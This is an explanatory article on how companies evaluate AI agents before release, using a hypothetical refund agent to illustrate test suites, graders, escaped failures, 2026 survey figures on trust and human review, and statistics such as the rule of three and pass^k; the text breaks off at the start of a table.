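# Confidence in AI agent reliability and the failures that pass internal tests

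## How companies test an AI agent before release

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Unlike a simple chatbot, it can act as well as reply, for example by looking up an order, changing a booking or sending money. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams whose agents prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, help sales staff with customer care and sort software incidents for engineers.

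A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a company runs on an agent before releasing or changing it. Some companies decide whether to release an agent based on the result alone. But half of the 157 enterprises in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported releasing an agent that passed its internal evaluation and then failed a customer.

Agents are harder to test than ordinary software because the same request can lead to different steps and different results. On a conventional refund page, a programmer has written the rules, so the same order number and date always produce the same answer, and a test that passes once will keep passing unless someone changes the code or the data. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, contrasts this with language models, which generate text piece by piece according to probabilities, so they can give several replies to one question.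 These differences can grow in an agent because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If one run searches for an order by email address and another by product name, the searches may return different orders and lead to different refunds. IBM adds in its explainer on agent testing that a mistake early in a long task may not surface until much later.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the same tasks, running each task five times per model. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, so the remaining variation came only from sources such as arithmetic rounding and server load. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it all five times. Average success therefore measures only part of an agent's reliability, which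 is how consistently it does its task correctly across repeated runs and changing conditions, with limited harm when it fails.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent can verify a customer's identity, search past orders, read the returns policy, issue a refund and send a confirmation email. Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, passes messages to the language model and carries out its tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, points out that an evaluation of "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. If the retailer swaps the model or rewrites the instructions, it has a new version to test.

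**Writing the cases.** The retailer's staff first write the test suite, a fixed collection of cases. Each case has a starting situation, a request and a criterion for success. In one case, a customer wants a refund for a $40 desk lamp bought twelve days ago, and the policy allows returns within 30 days. The agent succeeds if the orders database ends up with one new $40 refund against the lamp order and no other change.

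Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures in the bug tracker and support queue. Two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Each case should have a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every check, to prove that the case is solvable. The suite also needs requests that the agent should refuse, because if every case called for a refund, an agent that refunded everybody would get a perfect score.

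The retailer has to write its own reference answers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates agents that serve customers on behalf of many businesses. A promise to deliver in three days may be correct for one shop and made up for another, because their policies differ. Procedures also vary. One business, for example, may want its agent to ask for an order number before an email address. Someone who knows the business has to write down these policies and procedures before anyone can grade an answer. The retailer does this and ends up with 300 cases.

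**Running the agent.** To test refunds without moving real money, the retailer builds a copy of its orders database and a stand-in for the payment system. The agent also needs a customer to talk to. Luo and Gao explain that replaying old conversations works badly because a recorded "yes" or "that one" stops making sense once the agent asks a different question. People can play the customer, but they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Testers therefore usually give the role to a second language model, with instructions about who the customer is and what they want. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a public test of this kind, in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers under a written policy.

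Every run should start from a clean copy of the database. Otherwise, a refund left over from the previous run could make the next one pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance. The software that runs the evaluation records the messages, tool calls and intermediate results in a transcript.

**Grading the runs.** A grader, which can be a program, a person or another language model, decides whether a run passed. It can examine the transcript or the outcome, which is the state of the database and other systems at the end of the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

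Anthropic gives an example of how to grade an agent that handles a refund. A program checks that the support ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed". It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. A language model then grades the conversation on whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and stuck to the policy it had looked up.

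Testers combine graders in this way because each kind misses some faults. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and Yao and colleagues concede that a match is necessary but not sufficient. An agent could issue a return without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires, and the database would still match. Other faults appear only across a whole conversation, such as when an agent asks again for information the customer has already given or contradicts an earlier promise. No single reply looks wrong in these cases, so Luo and Gao grade the conversation as a unit.

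Testing is often less formal than this. Of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rule-based checks; some used more than one method. Three quarters of teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they warn against treating such figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Still, a retailer with 300 automated cases is probably better equipped to test its agent than many of those teams.

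**Computing the score.** The score is usually the percentage of cases the agent passed, which depends on how the company combines the graders' verdicts. Suppose that in the lamp case the agent refunds the right $40 but forgets the confirmation email. If the retailer requires every grader to pass the run, the run fails. If the retailer weights the graders and requires only a certain total, the same run may pass. Luo and Gao report two rates, one for failures of the agent and one for failures that occurred because the business never supplied the necessary information. They note that changing the rules for combining verdicts can change the reported result even when the conversations stay the same. Scores of 98% from two companies may therefore not be comparable.

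A release gate is the rule that determines whether a version goes live. The retailer sets its gate at 98%, or 294 of 300 cases, and the agent passes all 300.

A version's release can depend on a manager's judgment or on the score alone. A release manager can read the transcripts and hold back a version that scored exactly 98% because one of its six failures sent $400 to a stranger. She can also approve a version at 97% after finding that some of the failed cases had mistakes in their answer keys. But she provides little check if she approves every passing version without reading the transcripts. When release depends on the score alone, software releases a version once its score reaches the gate, and nobody has to read anything. Two thirds of the enterprises in VentureBeat's survey already allow this or are building towards it. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone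 has looked into the evaluation and read some of the transcripts.

Human review of a release is also different from human review of each action. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work before it takes effect, yet be unacceptable when it acts on its own. They suggest that companies set minimum levels of consistency and safety, as well as average success, before moving an agent from a pilot to production (live use by customers or staff). The retailer's agent issues refunds without a person approving them, so it falls under the stricter standard for agents that act on their own.

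The agent is now live and handles 60,000 conversations a month, or about 2,000 a day. If they arrived evenly around the clock, it would handle as many conversations as there are in the whole test suite in just over three and a half hours.

### A failure that reaches the customer

In one of those conversations, a customer has bought the same kettle twice, first for herself at a sale price of $35 and a week later for her sister at $50. Her sister's kettle arrived cracked, so she asks for a refund. The agent's search returns both orders, but it calls the refund tool with the number of the $35 order instead of the $50 one. It apologises for the damage, confirms a refund for the kettle and says the money should arrive within five days. The customer thanks it and leaves.

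The reply is polite and plausible, but wrong. The customer is $15 short, and the retailer's records now show a refund for a kettle that works. The error triggers no alert because the order number was valid, the amount matched that order and the payment went through. This is an escaped failure, meaning one that reaches a customer after the version passed its pre-deployment evaluation.

The same mistake would have been easy to catch in testing if the suite had included a customer with two similar orders. A grader could have compared the database with the correct final state, which whoever wrote the test case would have recorded beforehand. Live conversations have no such record, so someone must work out the correct final state afterwards. This is one reason why production monitoring, which means checking a live agent, is difficult.

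Mistakes of this type are plausible. Yao and colleagues found agents choosing the right tool but giving it the wrong details, though their 2024 scores are long out of date. In much newer tests on a corrected part of τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models committed far fewer violations overall, and severe ones were rare. A language model judged the violations, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

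### Four quantities that people confuse

Discussions of agent reliability often slide between four different things.

| Quantity | What it describes | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Cases passed, divided by cases run | 300 of 300, or 100% |
| Failure rate in production | Failed conversations, divided by all conversations | Unknown at release; 0.2% if 120 of a month's 60,000 conversations go wrong |
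| Share of companies with at least one failure | Companies that had a failure, divided by companies in the survey | No value for a single retailer |
| Confidence | What people in the organisation believe about the agent or its checks | For example, how far the release manager trusts the test suite |

An agent that scores 100% on its tests can still fail with customers. The score is a good guide to the failure rate only if the test cases resemble what customers ask, the graders are right, and there are enough runs to reveal uncommon failures. The first condition did not hold for the kettle conversation, which was unlike the test cases.

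The share of companies that have had a failure is an even worse measure of how often agents fail. Suppose that 100 retailers each run an agent that handles 60,000 conversations a month and fails once in every 10,000. Each retailer can expect six failures a month. If the failures occur independently, the chance that a given retailer has none is 0.9999 to the power of 60,000, or about 0.25%. Almost all 100 retailers would therefore have a failure that month, even though their agents get 99.99% of conversations right. A small firm whose agent fails in 2% of conversations, 200 times as often, but handles only 20 a month has about a two-in-three chance of a month without any failure. VentureBeat's figure of one half therefore does not show by itself whether agents fail often or rarely. It also leaves out failures that companies have not noticed, such as those of the retailer with the kettles.

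Confidence is what people believe about the agent, and it can change when the other three do not. A run of passing scores may raise it, as may a few months without complaints. But an absence of complaints is weak evidence. The customer with the kettles, for example, did not complain and even said thank you. Luo and Gao reject customer feedback as a main source of measurement because it is sparse and can come from a small group of users. Anthropic lists "false confidence" among the drawbacks of automated evaluations that do not match real patterns of use.

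When a company tests an agent before release, new evidence justifies more confidence only if that evidence would have been less likely with a worse agent. The retailer's release manager may be right to trust the agent more in September than she did in June, depending on what she has learned since. Running the same 300 cases again would add little, because an agent that mixes up similar orders would pass them again. Checking 1,000 real refunds against the orders they were meant for would add much more.

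## What the 2026 surveys found about trust and failures

In June, July and August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed companies about how they test AI agents and how far they trust the tests. From June to July, the share of respondents who fully trusted automated evaluation rose from 5% to 13%, while the share reporting an escaped failure at their company stayed at about half. Taken at face value, these results suggest that companies grew more confident even though their agents failed customers about as often as before.

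The evidence for that is weak, because only a handful of answers account for the rise in trust, and the failure figure would hardly have changed in a month even if escaped failures had stopped altogether. There was a larger change in the other direction in August, when fewer companies were willing to let agents deploy changes without human review.

### Who took part

The June survey had 157 respondents, all at organisations with at least 100 employees. According to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, it was one of five surveys on business AI that ran in parallel that month, with 573 respondents in total. The July survey had 108 respondents and the August survey had 140.

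VentureBeat rebuilt its questionnaire for June and did not compare the results with its April and May data, because the questions and the sample had changed. The series therefore starts in June, with no earlier month for comparison, but VentureBeat's article on the June results, *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), described confidence in automated testing as "collapsing".

Respondents volunteered, and they were different people each month. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes the July and August groups as VentureBeat readers and panel members. People who volunteer for a survey on agent testing probably work with agents more than most managers do, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. Differences between months may also be due only to the change in respondents.

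The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases rose from 38% in June to 44% in July and 53% in August. In June, 37% of respondents listed their job as "other", so it is unclear how many of them work on agent testing themselves.

### Full trust in automated evaluation

The 5% and 13% figures come from a VentureBeat question about which limitation most reduced respondents' trust in automated agent evaluation. In June, the most common answer, at 29%, was that evaluations match real-world outcomes poorly. Another 21% chose bias or inconsistency, 18% chose a lack of explanation for the verdicts, and 17% chose data leakage or privacy. The 5% who "fully trust" automated evaluation are the respondents who named no limitation.

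This is a demanding standard. The other 95% includes both a release manager who relies on automated tests every day but wishes they explained their verdicts better and one who thinks the tests are worthless, so the average level of trust could rise or fall a good deal without changing the 5%. Other surveys use different standards. *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2025), a Fortune article, reports a Harvard Business Review survey in which 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own. That survey measured trust in the agents, whereas VentureBeat asked about the tests.

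*85% of companies burned by an AI mistake* (2026), a summary of the July results by the consultancy Renascence, gives 13% as the share who trust automated evaluation. It leaves out the word "fully", which makes the other 87% sound more distrustful than they may be.

If everyone answered the question, the percentages correspond to 8 people out of 157 in June and 14 out of 108 in July. To see whether chance could explain the difference, suppose for a moment that both groups were random samples of companies. The standard error of the difference between two shares is then

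√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two months and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. For full trust this is √(0.051 × 0.949/157 + 0.130 × 0.870/108), or about 3.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rise of 7.9 points, so it runs from a little under 1 point to about 15. Zero lies just outside the interval, which makes the rise statistically significant at the 5% level, but only just. If two of July's 14 had named a limitation, the interval would have included zero.

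Even this result probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The formula accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, but these respondents chose to take part. The survey also produces dozens of percentages each month, and the ones that change most get the attention. If nothing has really changed, the chance that at least one of ten independent comparisons appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

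By contrast, the share of respondents who chose the main complaint, poor match with real outcomes, fell from 29% to 19% in July. The same formula gives a margin of error of about 10 points for that 10-point fall, so the interval runs from roughly zero to 20 points. The fall narrowly misses statistical significance on the published percentages, but these are rounded, and the unrounded figures could put it on either side of the threshold.

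A fall in this answer also does not necessarily mean that fewer people saw a mismatch. Each respondent named only the limitation that reduced their trust most, so someone who worried about the mismatch in both months would have left the 29% if privacy had become their bigger worry by July. The two figures also come from one question whose answers add up to 100%, so a rise in full trust has to come with a fall in another answer. The two changes are therefore not independent signs of growing confidence.

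Respondents may also have judged their tests by consistency rather than by whether they reduced failures. In June, VentureBeat asked companies for their main measure of success in evaluation. Consistency, meaning the same verdict on the same behaviour every time, came first with 36%, while only 18% chose a reduction in failures. A test suite without any customer who has two similar orders will do well on consistency, because it will pass the refund agent from the previous section every time, even though the agent refunds the wrong order.

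### Why the failure figure hardly moved

VentureBeat asked respondents whether their organisation had deployed an agent or language-model feature in the past 12 months that passed internal evaluations and then caused a customer-facing failure. In June, 50% said yes, and a quarter of all respondents said it had happened more than once. Another 36% said no, 8% ran no pre-deployment evaluations and 6% did not track causes closely enough to know.

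A "yes" can refer to many kinds of events. The feature doesn't have to be an agent; it could be a tool that summarises product reviews. The failure could be an incorrect output, a broken workflow or a quality incident, so a wrong opening time counts the same as a $400 refund to the wrong person. The evaluation may not have been thorough. In June, 17% of respondents had no dedicated tool for evaluating agents, and at some of those companies "passed" may mean that a few colleagues tried the feature and liked it.

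In July the figure was 49%, and 24% reported more than one failure. Renascence took this as a sign that the underlying problem persisted while trust rose. But the June survey had already covered 11 of the 12 months in the July survey.

If escaped failures had stopped completely at the start of July, the share of companies with a failure in the previous 12 months would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. A company would have changed its answer from yes to no only if all its failures were in the one month that dropped out of the 12-month period. In June, about 25% of companies had had exactly one failure in the previous 12 months. If those failures were spread evenly across the year, about 2% of companies had theirs in the month that dropped out.

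A survey of this size cannot detect a change from 50% to 49%. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 11. The two surveys therefore do not show that the figure was unchanged.

The figure counts companies rather than failures per use, so it can rise even while agents improve. The small firm from the previous section, whose agent failed in 2% of its 20 conversations a month, had about a two-in-three chance of a month without a failure. If the firm halves the failure rate to 1% but grows to 200 conversations a month, that chance drops to about 13% (0.99^200 ≈ 0.134), and the firm becomes much more likely to answer yes.

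Companies can also report only the failures they know about. In June, VentureBeat asked companies what their live monitoring was built to check. For 51%, it covered only whether the agent was functioning, as measured by uptime, response speed, cost and errors. Another 23% had automated checks on whether the agent's answers and actions were right. The remaining quarter or so relied on occasional reviews or did not know. Even with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points on each figure, monitoring only whether the agent was functioning was clearly more common in this sample than automatically checking whether it was right.

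The kettle refund would have looked normal to a company that monitors only whether its agent is functioning. Some of the 36% who reported no escaped failure have probably had one that nobody noticed, so the true share of surveyed companies with such a failure in the past year was probably above 50%. Managers who never hear of these failures may come to trust their tests more.

### Companies that had already had a failure

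In July, VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* compared companies that had had an escaped failure with those that had not. The rise in full trust in automated evaluation came mainly from companies without one. Companies that had had a failure trusted automated evaluation much less, as one would expect if people learn from experience. However, only about 14 respondents fully trusted it in July, so any split between the two groups depends on very few answers.

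More surprisingly, companies that had experienced a failure were also more likely to be removing human review. Renascence reported in its headline that 85% of companies "burned by an AI mistake" are hurrying to remove the people who could spot another.

That headline is broader than the survey question behind it. In June, VentureBeat asked whether organisations would let an agent deploy a change to code or systems without human review if the change passed automated tests. The wording fits an agent that edits a company's software better than one that handles refunds. A "yes" could mean that the company already allowed this for low-risk agents or was preparing its systems to allow it within 12 months. For example, the 85% would include a company that lets an agent correct spelling on its website but has an engineer check everything else.

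The 85% should also be compared with the figure for companies that reported no failure. About 53 of the 108 companies had had a failure, so 85% is around 45 of them. Among all companies that deployed agents, the July figure for release without review was 75%. If both percentages have the same base, the figure for companies without a reported failure must have been about 65%. With about 50 companies in each group, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so the difference is probably more than chance but could be small.

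VentureBeat interprets the gap as cause and effect, writing that experiencing a failure "accelerates the adoption of agent autonomy". A company might, for example, discover that a human reviewer had approved the faulty version, conclude that review added little and put its money into better automated tests. But a survey that asks each company only once cannot show whether the failure or the plan to remove review came first.

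The same pattern would appear if some companies used more agents than others. Imagine 50 companies with one agent each and 50 with ten each, where every agent has a 10% chance of an escaped failure in a year. About 5 of the companies with one agent will have a failure, compared with about 33 of those with ten. Suppose also that 90% of the companies with ten agents are moving towards release without review, because they have too many changes to check by hand, compared with 50% of the companies with one agent. Then 85% of the companies that had a failure are moving towards release without review, compared with 61% of the rest, even though no company in this example reacts to a failure.

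These numbers are invented, but they show how easily a difference in the number of agents could produce the July result. The June survey slightly supports this explanation. Of the companies with 2,500 or more employees, 70% allowed or were building towards release without review, compared with 64% of smaller ones. The larger companies were also more likely to have had an escaped failure (54% compared with 48%). VentureBeat presents this as a warning to the leaders of large enterprises, but one would also expect it if large companies run more agents. However, with only 57 large companies and 100 smaller ones, each 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the number of employees is only a rough guide to the number of agents.

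The way the questions are set up may also make the two answers correlate. A company without pre-deployment evaluations cannot have had a feature pass them and then fail, and it cannot release changes based on evaluation results unless it builds some evaluations first. These companies were 8% of respondents in June. Counting them among the companies that had no failure lowers that group's figure for release without review, whatever effect failures have.

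Cause and effect could also run the other way. In June, 34% of companies already let some agents deploy changes without review, which may have let more failures through. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many agents each company runs, when its failures happened and when it changed its release rule. Following the same companies for a year would be better still.

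If VentureBeat's explanation is right, more failures should eventually lead to more automation. In August the share of companies reporting a failure was, if anything, higher, but willingness to remove human review fell.

### The August reversal

Plumb reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already allowed some production changes without human review or were building towards it, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. In the same survey, 61% of companies that run pre-deployment evaluations reported a failure that got past them in the past 12 months.

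These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from June because the two sets exclude different companies. June's 50% must be a share of all respondents, although the report describes it as a share of the companies that run evaluations, because the four answers (50%, 36%, 8% and 6%) add up to 100% only with the 8% that run no evaluations included. Excluding that 8% raises the 50% to 50/92, or about 54%.

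The figures for release without review need the same treatment. The June figure of 66% is a share of all respondents. Another 22% ruled the practice out, and the remaining 12% gave some other answer, such as having no autonomous agents. The share among companies with agents was therefore between 66%, if all of that 12% had agents, and 75% (66/88), if none did. In August, 27% of all respondents already allowed release without review and 20% were building towards it, for a total of 47%.

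| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Escaped failure in the past 12 months, all respondents | 50% | 49% | about 56% |
| Escaped failure, companies that run evaluations | about 54% | about 53% | 61% |
| Release without review allowed or planned, all respondents | 66% | at most 75% | 47% |
| Release without review allowed or planned, companies that deploy agents | 66% to 75% | 75% | 56% |

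The estimates for escaped failures in July and August assume that 8% of companies again ran no evaluations.

Calculated on the same base, escaped failures rose from about 54% in June to 61% in August. That 7-point rise has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it may be due to chance. The published figures rose by 11 points, from 50% to 61%, but at least a third of that increase comes from the change of base.

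The fall in release without review is too large to dismiss in this way. Among all respondents, it fell 19 points between June and August, with a margin of about 11 points. Among companies that deploy agents, it fell 19 points between July and August, with a margin of 12 or 13 points if about 95 of July's 108 respondents had agents. Both results are much stronger than the one for full trust.

Most of the fall was in the share of all respondents building towards release without review, which went from 33% in June to 20% in August. The share already allowing it went from 34% to 27%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Companies can easily drop or postpone a plan to change their release process within 12 months, so they may have become more cautious about their next step without changing much in how they release software today.

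Final decision-makers made up a larger share of respondents in August, but Plumb notes that the drop also appears within that group, where release without review fell from 88% to 61%. The change in the mix should have raised the overall figure, because decision-makers favored release without review more than other respondents did in both months. If decision-makers were as likely as the others to work at a company with agents, the figures for the others must have been about 65% in July and 50% in August, and August's overall 56% would have been about 55% with July's mix.

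Other differences between the two groups are harder to rule out. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Plumb takes this as increased adoption and contrasts it with the falling support for release without review. That would mean more than a quarter of the companies in this market started using OpenAI's tools within about a month. It seems more likely that the August survey reached a different set of companies, more of them OpenAI customers. Those companies may already have had different views on human review in July, when they weren't surveyed.

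Plumb writes that the findings point to a meaningful shift "within the surveyed organizations". But the July and August respondents were separate groups, so the surveys did not track changes within any organisation. A real fall in willingness is still the most natural explanation for a 19-point drop, especially as the drop appears among decision-makers too, though how much of it is real is unknown.

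The reason for it is also unclear. Plumb notes that the August respondents answered before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, so they cannot have been reacting to it. Companies' spending plans also changed little. In July, 31% said human review would be the reliability investment that grew most over the next year, compared with 30% in August. The share choosing automated evaluation rose from 19% to 21%.

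## What a passing score proves, and what repeated runs add

The refund agent passed all 300 of its cases, but an agent that fails one request in 200 would do the same about 22% of the time. A clean result therefore rules out high failure rates but not low ones, and testing more cases lets it rule out lower rates.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose that the agent fails a share p of all requests, and that the test cases are independent of one another and resemble what customers ask (which they often don't). The chance of passing one case is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, statisticians set aside any failure rate that would have produced the clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

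(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and applies it to samples of more than 30.

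For the refund agent, n is 300, so its failure rate could be as high as 1% despite its perfect score. At 60,000 conversations a month, that would mean 600 failures.

| Clean cases | Highest failure rate still compatible with them | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3,600 |
| 300 | 1% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 |

To show that the agent fails fewer than one customer in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 test cases with no failures, 100 times as many as its present suite contains. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and the retailer would then need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

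A version needs to score only 98% to pass the retailer's gate, which allows six failures in 300. A version with six failures could have a true failure rate of up to about 3.9%, or more than 2,300 failures a month. A version that fails 3% of requests has about a one-in-five chance of passing.

The 1% is an upper limit, so it makes a poor forecast. If the release manager had thought every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test, her best estimate afterwards would be 1 in 302, or about 200 failures a month. She probably knows more than that. If checks on earlier versions found about one wrong refund in 1,000, 300 clean cases should hardly change that estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such knowledge openly, and warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

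*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that people comparing two versions can mistakenly compare an estimated failure rate with an upper limit. Suppose a new version has passed all 100 of its test cases, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3%, while the old version failed 20 of 1,000, for an estimated rate of 2%. A manager who keeps the old version because 2% is less than 3% has compared the old version's estimated rate with the new version's upper limit.

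Adding the limits for separate steps also overstates the limit for the whole task. Suppose the retailer tests the identity check, the order search and the refund separately, and each step passes all 300 of its cases. The limit on each step's failure rate is then 1%, and the three limits add up to 3%. But three steps that each failed 1% of the time would pass all 900 cases less than once in 8,000 attempts, so the correct limit for their combined failure rate is still about 1%.

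The rule also assumes that every case adds new information. If the staff wrote 30 basic situations and reworded each ten times, and the agent either passes every version of a situation or fails every version, the suite has only 30 independent cases and the limit is 10%.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Engineers rarely test one version and stop. They try different models, instructions and tools, and release whichever version scores best.

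A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300 cases. If the retailer tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes every case is 1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰, or about 63%. Any version that passes every case will look better than those that don't, even though all 20 fail customers equally often.

Rerunning one version until it passes has the same effect. If the 3% version's failures vary at random from run to run, a team that allows itself 20 attempts will get it through the 98% gate about 99% of the time. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures such chance movements by rerunning an unchanged setup on a tool-calling benchmark and rewording its prompts. The retailer could do this too. A version that fails a random 2% of cases will usually score between 96.4% and 99.6% on a suite of 300,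 so a new version that scores one point higher may be no better.

The 63% figure changes when all 20 versions take the same 300 cases, especially if they also share a model and most of their code, because they then tend to pass or fail together. At the extreme, 20 versions that behave identically all pass or all fail, so the chance that at least one passes is 5%, the same as for a single version. For real versions, the chance is somewhere between 5% and 63%. For the same reason, 20 clean results on one suite are much weaker evidence than 20 on separate suites.

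All of this applies to versions the engineers settled on before seeing any results. But they usually look at the failed cases, fix the agent and run the same suite again, which makes a shared suite much less informative.

Suppose customers make 1,000 equally common kinds of request and the agent gets 30 of them wrong, a failure rate of 3%. The suite covers 300 of the 1,000 kinds, so on average it catches nine of the 30 faults. The engineers fix all nine, and the next version passes all 300 tests, although the fixes removed only 30% of the faults. The agent still gets the other 21 kinds of request wrong, a failure rate of 2.1%, or about 1,260 failures a month. The rule of three would put the rate at 1% at most.

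A second set of 300 cases, drawn at random from customers' requests and kept from the engineers, would show the difference. An agent with a 2.1% failure rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300. Once the engineers start fixing failures from the second set, it becomes as uninformative as the first.

### Running each case more than once

The retailer could also run each of its 300 cases 100 times. Those 30,000 runs would measure how consistently the agent handles the same tasks, but they wouldn't show that it fails fewer than one customer in 10,000, because repeating the suite doesn't test any request that is missing from it.

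Two common scores for repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on what an agent can do with repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on its consistent performance. Pass@k comes from tests of code-writing models, where a programmer can generate several programs and keep one that works. A customer with a cracked kettle gets one attempt, so pass^k is closer to what she cares about.

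If an agent succeeds at task t with probability p_t on each attempt, its pass^k is the average of (p_t)^k over all tasks. Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can therefore have different pass^8 scores. If one always fails the same tenth of tasks and always passes the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. If the other has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

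Either agent would fail customers 6,000 times a month, but the retailer could do much more about the steady agent's failures. A single run of the suite shows which cases the steady agent fails, and the retailer can send requests like those to its staff. The erratic agent's failures are not confined to any such group of requests. One run of a case has only a 10% chance of showing its fault, and eight runs have a 57% chance. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, the rule of three again applies, and the retailer would need about 300 runs of that one case for a 95% chance of seeing it.

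In practice p_t is unknown. If a task has c successes in n runs, an unbiased estimate of its pass^k is the number of ways to pick k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k of the n runs. Four successes in five runs give 6/10, or 60%, for pass^2, slightly below the 64% from squaring the 80% success rate.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls the result that drew attention to it, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all of eight attempts. Those scores are old, but they are useful for learning to read the measure. For a given average success rate, pass^k can range from the average to the power of k, when every task is equally likely to fail, up to the average itself, when the same tasks always fail and the rest always pass. For GPT-4o the limits were about 2% and 61%,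 so 25% means that the model solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a more recent example on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A model with 32 billion parameters succeeded on 81.6% of retail tasks on one attempt and on 56.1% in all four attempts. The four-attempt rate would be 82% if the same tasks failed every time, and 44% if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success. The actual rate is closer to 44%, so a large share of this model's failures occurred on some runs of a task but not others.

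In other tests from 2026, agents mostly failed the same tasks on every run. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5 did best of 18 models on routine business tasks, solving 52% of them in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36%. On the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 rose only to about 60%. If that scoring accepts any one success in five runs, the model failed around 40% of the tasks every time, and its results varied between runs on only about 8%. Toloka sells training data and evaluation to AI developers and chose the tasks itself, so the low scores may reflect that choice more than the difficulty of business work in general.

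*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests newer models on multi-stage analytical tasks, which it groups as "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 11%. The same failures recurred on each attempt, so retrying would have helped little. On the "stop" tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3, so it passed each task on either all three attempts or none. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on "stop" and steadier on "go", and Claude Sonnet 5 was the reverse, so consistency on one kind of task is a poor guide to consistency on another.

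Pass^k is still an average over tasks, so it can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. A new version of the refund agent might become dependable on 15 cases and undependable on 15 others without changing pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* therefore compares repeated runs of the same task under two conditions and tests the differences statistically. A simple test counts how many cases got better and how many got worse. If 30 cases changed and 22 of them got worse, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time, and the retailer would have good reason to hold the new version back.

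### Twelve measures of reliability

Steady results on the same task are only part of what makes an agent reliable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other fields where failures are dangerous define reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means coping when conditions change. Predictability means the system's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded, and safety means failures do limited harm. The team divided these concerns into twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

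| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
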